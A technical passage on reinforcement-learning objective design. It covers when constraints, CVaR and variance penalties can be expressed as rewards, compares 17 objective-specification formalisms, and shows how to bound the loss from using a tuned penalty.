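The second row is simple once the state includes the time. Suppose one reward has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.9. The designer can use 0.99 for both and multiply the second reward by (0.9/0.99)^t at step t. After 50 steps, this multiplier is below 1 per cent.

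In the first four rows, the objective is the expected value of a function of the history, so a reward on the larger state reproduces the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one.

A limit on expected cost cannot always be replaced by a reward, even if the state includes the full history. An MDP whose states are whole histories is still an MDP, so for any reward on it, some deterministic policy is optimal. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the agent makes its only decision on the first step, when it has no history to use. The best policy within the cost limit has to randomize that decision, moving with probability exactly 1/4 when the agent starts on the left.

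A designer could also put the randomness into the state. Suppose the state includes a random whole number from 1 to 4. Then "move if the number is 1" is a deterministic policy, and a reward can make it the only optimal one. But to write that reward, the designer has to know that the agent should move a quarter of the time, which means solving the constrained problem first.

### Why the right threshold is enough and the right multiplier isn't

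CVaR and constraints each need a number from outside the reward, which is the threshold b for CVaR and the multiplier λ for a constraint. An agent that maximises the reward for the right b always finds a policy with the best CVaR, but an agent that maximises the reward for the right λ may still break the constraint's limit.

Let J_b(π) be the expected return of policy π under the fixed reward for threshold b. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the CVaR of π is the highest J_b(π) over all b, so

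best CVaR = max over π of [max over b of J_b(π)].

Let b\* be the best threshold and let π′ be any policy that maximises J_b\*. Then

CVaR of π′ ≥ J_b\*(π′) = best CVaR.

The inequality holds because the CVaR of π′ is a maximum over all thresholds, including b\*. So π′ must have the best CVaR. The same argument works for the variance penalty, with m in place of b.

There may still be ties, as when an agent wastes money after good luck, but they do no harm to the CVaR.

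A constrained problem has a minimum inside the maximum:

max over π of [min over λ ≥ 0 of J₀(π) + λ(J₁(π) − c)].

The main expected return is J₀, and J₁ must be at least c. For a fixed policy π, we minimise J₀(π) + λ(J₁(π) − c) over λ ≥ 0. If π meets the constraint, the minimum is J₀(π), at λ = 0. If π breaks it, a large enough λ makes the expression as low as we like. Now suppose λ\* is the right multiplier and π′ maximises the expression at λ\*. The value at λ\* is only an upper bound on the minimum for π′, which can be much lower, so maximising at λ\* doesn't guarantee that π′ solves the constrained problem.

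In the two-state example, every policy gets the same score at the correct multiplier, including policies that break the limit. The relief agency has the same problem because its objective is to maximize the minimum value across villages. Equal weights on the villages are correct, but they give every way of sending the lorry the same score.

Neither a larger state nor a reward with fixed b reproduces the objective's full ranking of policies. With b = 6 and α = 0.5, a certain return of 2 scores 6 − 4/0.5 = −2, while an even chance of 0 or 12 scores 6 − 3/0.5 = 0. Their CVaRs are 2 and 0, so the fixed reward ranks them in the wrong order. A larger state can't correct this, because CVaR, variance penalties and constraints all violate the independence axiom, which expected rewards always satisfy, even when defined on full histories. If training stops short of the optimum, the designer should therefore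 compare candidate policies by the objective itself, recomputing the best b for each one.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

A designer can also replace expected reward with another form of objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Rohan Subramani, Marcus Williams and colleagues, compares 17 formalisms for stating objectives. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy order that the other can. For finite environments and stationary policies, the paper proves whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

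Five of the formalisms are especially useful for seeing the differences.

- Linear temporal logic ranks policies by the probability that a formula is true of the run.
- The limit average reward is the average reward per step over the long run.
- A reward machine has a few internal states that change during the run and decide which reward function applies. It is a ready-made way to add flags to the state.
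- Regularised reinforcement learning adjusts each reward by a function of the policy's action probabilities, as an entropy bonus does.
- An outer nonlinear reward applies a function to the expected return. (A utility function, by contrast, applies to the return of each run before averaging.)

Each of these five formalisms can express an ordering of policies that none of the other four can. The table gives a small example of each main gap, including some that involve other formalisms.

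| Task | What can express it | What can't | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery robot must never park, and all policies that might park are equally bad | Temporal logic, limit average | Markov rewards, reward machines | The value has to jump when the chance of continuing reaches 1, but expected discounted return changes smoothly |
| Rank three rooms, where the agent enters one and stays | Markov rewards, limit average | Temporal logic | A formula is true or false of each run, so two rooms must tie |
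| Collect one payment before settling in the same room forever | Markov rewards, temporal logic | Limit average | One payment doesn't change a long-run average |
| Take exactly one of two payments | Reward machines | Markov rewards, regularised learning | The two good policies and the two bad ones have the same total value |
| Reach a goal with probability at least 1/2, with no credit for more | Outer nonlinear rewards | The expected value of any function of the run | An expected value that rises up to 1/2 goes on rising |
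| Choose left or right once, with equal probability | Regularised learning | The expected value of any function of the run | The fair choice scores halfway between left and right |
| Put safety strictly before speed | A ranking of lists of expected returns | Any numerical score for policies | There aren't enough separate ranges of numbers |

The last row goes further than the earlier result that a Markov reward can't put safety strictly first. Any scores that did so would need a separate range for each level of safety, running from the slowest policy at that level to the fastest. Each range would contain a fraction that no other range contains. But randomised policies provide a continuum of safety levels, and there are only countably many fractions, so no such scores exist.

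Some of the proofs that two formalisms are equally expressive rely on constructions that no one could use. For example, Subramani and colleagues prove that a function of the return can express anything that a function of the whole trajectory can. If γ is 0.1 and each of up to nine possible transitions has its own whole-number reward from 0 to 8, the decimal digits of the return record the trajectory. In a sense, this takes the larger-state reply to its limit by encoding the entire history in one number, but no computer can store infinitely many digits. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the comparison with limited precision. Another equivalence needs a separate reward for every possible transition, which means 1,600 rewards with 20 states and 4 actions.

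They conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They prove their claims about expressiveness but only suspect the claim about optimisation, since they did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise.

Some of the results would also change for agents with memory. A ranking of occupancy measures can express everything that a reward machine can if policies are stationary, but not if they can depend on the history. For example, a reward machine can give reward for choosing the opposite of a coin flip and none for matching it. The two policies have the same occupancy measure, so a ranking of occupancy measures must rank them equally. All the proofs that one formalism can't express another still hold for agents with memory, but whether the positive results hold is, in many cases, an open question.

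Subramani and colleagues also question how much a designer gains from the most expressive formalisms. If only finitely many runs are possible, a designer who accepts the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms needs only a larger state. A designer who must keep a whole fleet within a budget has good reason to reject the independence axiom, and so needs more than a larger state.

None of the 17 formalisms is modal, and adding a modal one would change nothing under this definition of expressiveness. The definition compares formalisms one environment at a time, so the designer may choose a new objective for each environment. In a single environment, a modal reward is an ordinary reward, by the first half of Theorem 3, so modal and Markov rewards produce exactly the same policy orders. For the two rooms in the last section, the designer would write one reward for a working door and another for a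 stuck one, and this would count as success under the definition. Modal rewards would be strictly more expressive than Markov rewards if the definition instead required one specification to give the right order in every environment with the same states and actions, as the two rooms show.

### Is reward enough?

These results bear on a wider dispute about intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. According to Subramani and colleagues, that paper argues that agents need several rewards and that a single reward is insufficient for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence.

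Bowling and colleagues stress that the proposal by Silver and colleagues differs from Sutton's reward hypothesis. The proposal concerns what an agent might become by maximising a reward, while the hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express. An agent could become very capable by maximising a reward that doesn't express what its designer wants. The theorems about policy orders therefore don't refute the proposal, and the proposal could be true without helping a designer who has a constrained objective.

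Whether a designer needs several rewards is a more practical question. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. If these are combined into a single reward, the size of the accident penalty determines how much delay the taxi will accept to reduce the risk of an accident, and the designer may not know the right trade-off in advance. A defender of a single reward can still argue that saving energy needs no separate reward, because the taxi loses fares when its battery is flat.

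Keeping the rewards separate lets the designer postpone deciding how to combine them. Szepesvári describes coverage sets, which contain an optimal policy for every way the designer might later combine the rewards. In the earlier example, a clinic had to divide a budget between two equally common conditions, A and B. If the clinic will later set a price on each unit of spending, its coverage set needs only three policies: treating everyone, treating only A and treating nobody.

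A list of rewards becomes an objective only when the agent has a rule for combining them. If the rule is a weighted sum, the result is a single reward again. Bowling and colleagues point out that a rule that no single reward can express must violate at least one of their axioms. Separate rewards are therefore most useful to a designer who has a real limit to respect or hasn't yet decided how to trade one reward against another.

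### When a tuned penalty is good enough

Many designers will still prefer a single reward with a penalty, since every standard algorithm can use it. A large enough penalty is exact when the limit is an absolute prohibition that some policy can obey. A penalty is also right when the limit can be exceeded at a known cost. For example, if the clinic can borrow at a known cost whenever it overspends, the reward should include that cost, which a fixed budget would only approximate.

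The clinic's actual limit is 1 per patient. The designer might try to meet it by raising the penalty on spending until the policy stays within budget.

| Price per unit spent | Best policy | Benefit per patient | Spending per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Treat everyone | 7 | 1.5 |
| Between 4 and 6 | Treat only A | 3 | 0.5 |
| Above 6 | Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 4, spending jumps from 1.5 to 0.5, and tuning the price cannot bring it to 1. A jump across the limit is a clear sign that a penalty is a poor substitute for the constraint. Tuning misses the best policy within the budget, which treats half of the patients with B and has a benefit of 5. It also misses the best deterministic policy within the budget, which treats only B for a benefit of 4, because some other policy scores higher at every price.

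The designer can bound the loss without solving the constrained problem. Suppose a policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, and its cost is within the limit d. No other policy has a higher priced score, and a policy within the limit can cost at most d, so

reward lost ≤ λ × (d − cost of the policy).

For a penalty weight just above 4, the bound is about 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, which equals the clinic's actual loss. If the trained policy's penalized score is ε below the best possible, the bound grows by ε.

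The same bound shows why penalties do better when there are many small decisions. Suppose the clinic sees fifty equally common conditions, each costing at most 2 to treat, and no two treatments offer the same benefit per unit of cost. Each jump in spending is then at most 2/50 = 0.04 per patient. At a price of 4, the loss is at most 0.16 per patient. Most clinics would accept that loss to avoid choosing at random whom to treat.

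For risk, too, the designer can often bound the loss from using a simpler reward. An agent that maximises the mean and ignores a variance penalty of weight w loses at most w times the variance of its own return, since no policy can score above the highest mean. In the coin problem with w = 3, this bound is 0.75 and the actual loss is 0.25. For CVaR, training with a threshold b that is too low by δ loses at most δ, while training with one that is too high by δ can lose as much as (1/α − 1) × δ, or 19δ when α is 0.05, so a designer who is unsure of b has reason to guess low.

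If the approximate reward gives every policy an expected return within ε of its true score, the policy with the highest approximate return scores at most 2ε below the best policy. But small errors at each step add up. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can change the return by 1, which allows a loss of up to 2. No bound of this kind is small in every problem, since in the two-state example the policy chosen with a fixed penalty can score almost as badly as the worst policy.

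A designer can also end up with an approximate reward without choosing one. Subramani and colleagues note that many existing methods for learning a reward fit a number to each transition, which assumes that the objective is Markov. These methods have worked well for some tasks, such as teaching a simulated agent to do backflips. But suppose people prefer taking exactly one of two payments to taking both or neither. Two policies are then good and two are bad, which gives four comparisons between a good policy and a bad one. In at least two of them, any Markov reward ranks the bad policy higher or ranks the two policies equally, and more feedback does not change this. If a learned reward keeps mispredicting the same comparisons as the data grows, the designer should suspect that the objective needs a larger state or a different form.

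A well-tuned penalty can stop enforcing its limit when conditions change. Suppose the clinic sets its penalty at 4.5 per unit of cost and treats only A. A better drug then raises the benefit of treating B from 8 to 10. Treating B costs 2, so its penalized value is 10 − 9 = 1, and the clinic treats everyone. It spends 1.5 per patient, well over its budget, but its penalized score rises from 0.75 to 1.25, so a designer who watches only the reward will see an improvement. Anyone who uses a penalty in place of a limit should measure the limited quantity separately and retune the penalty when that quantity changes.
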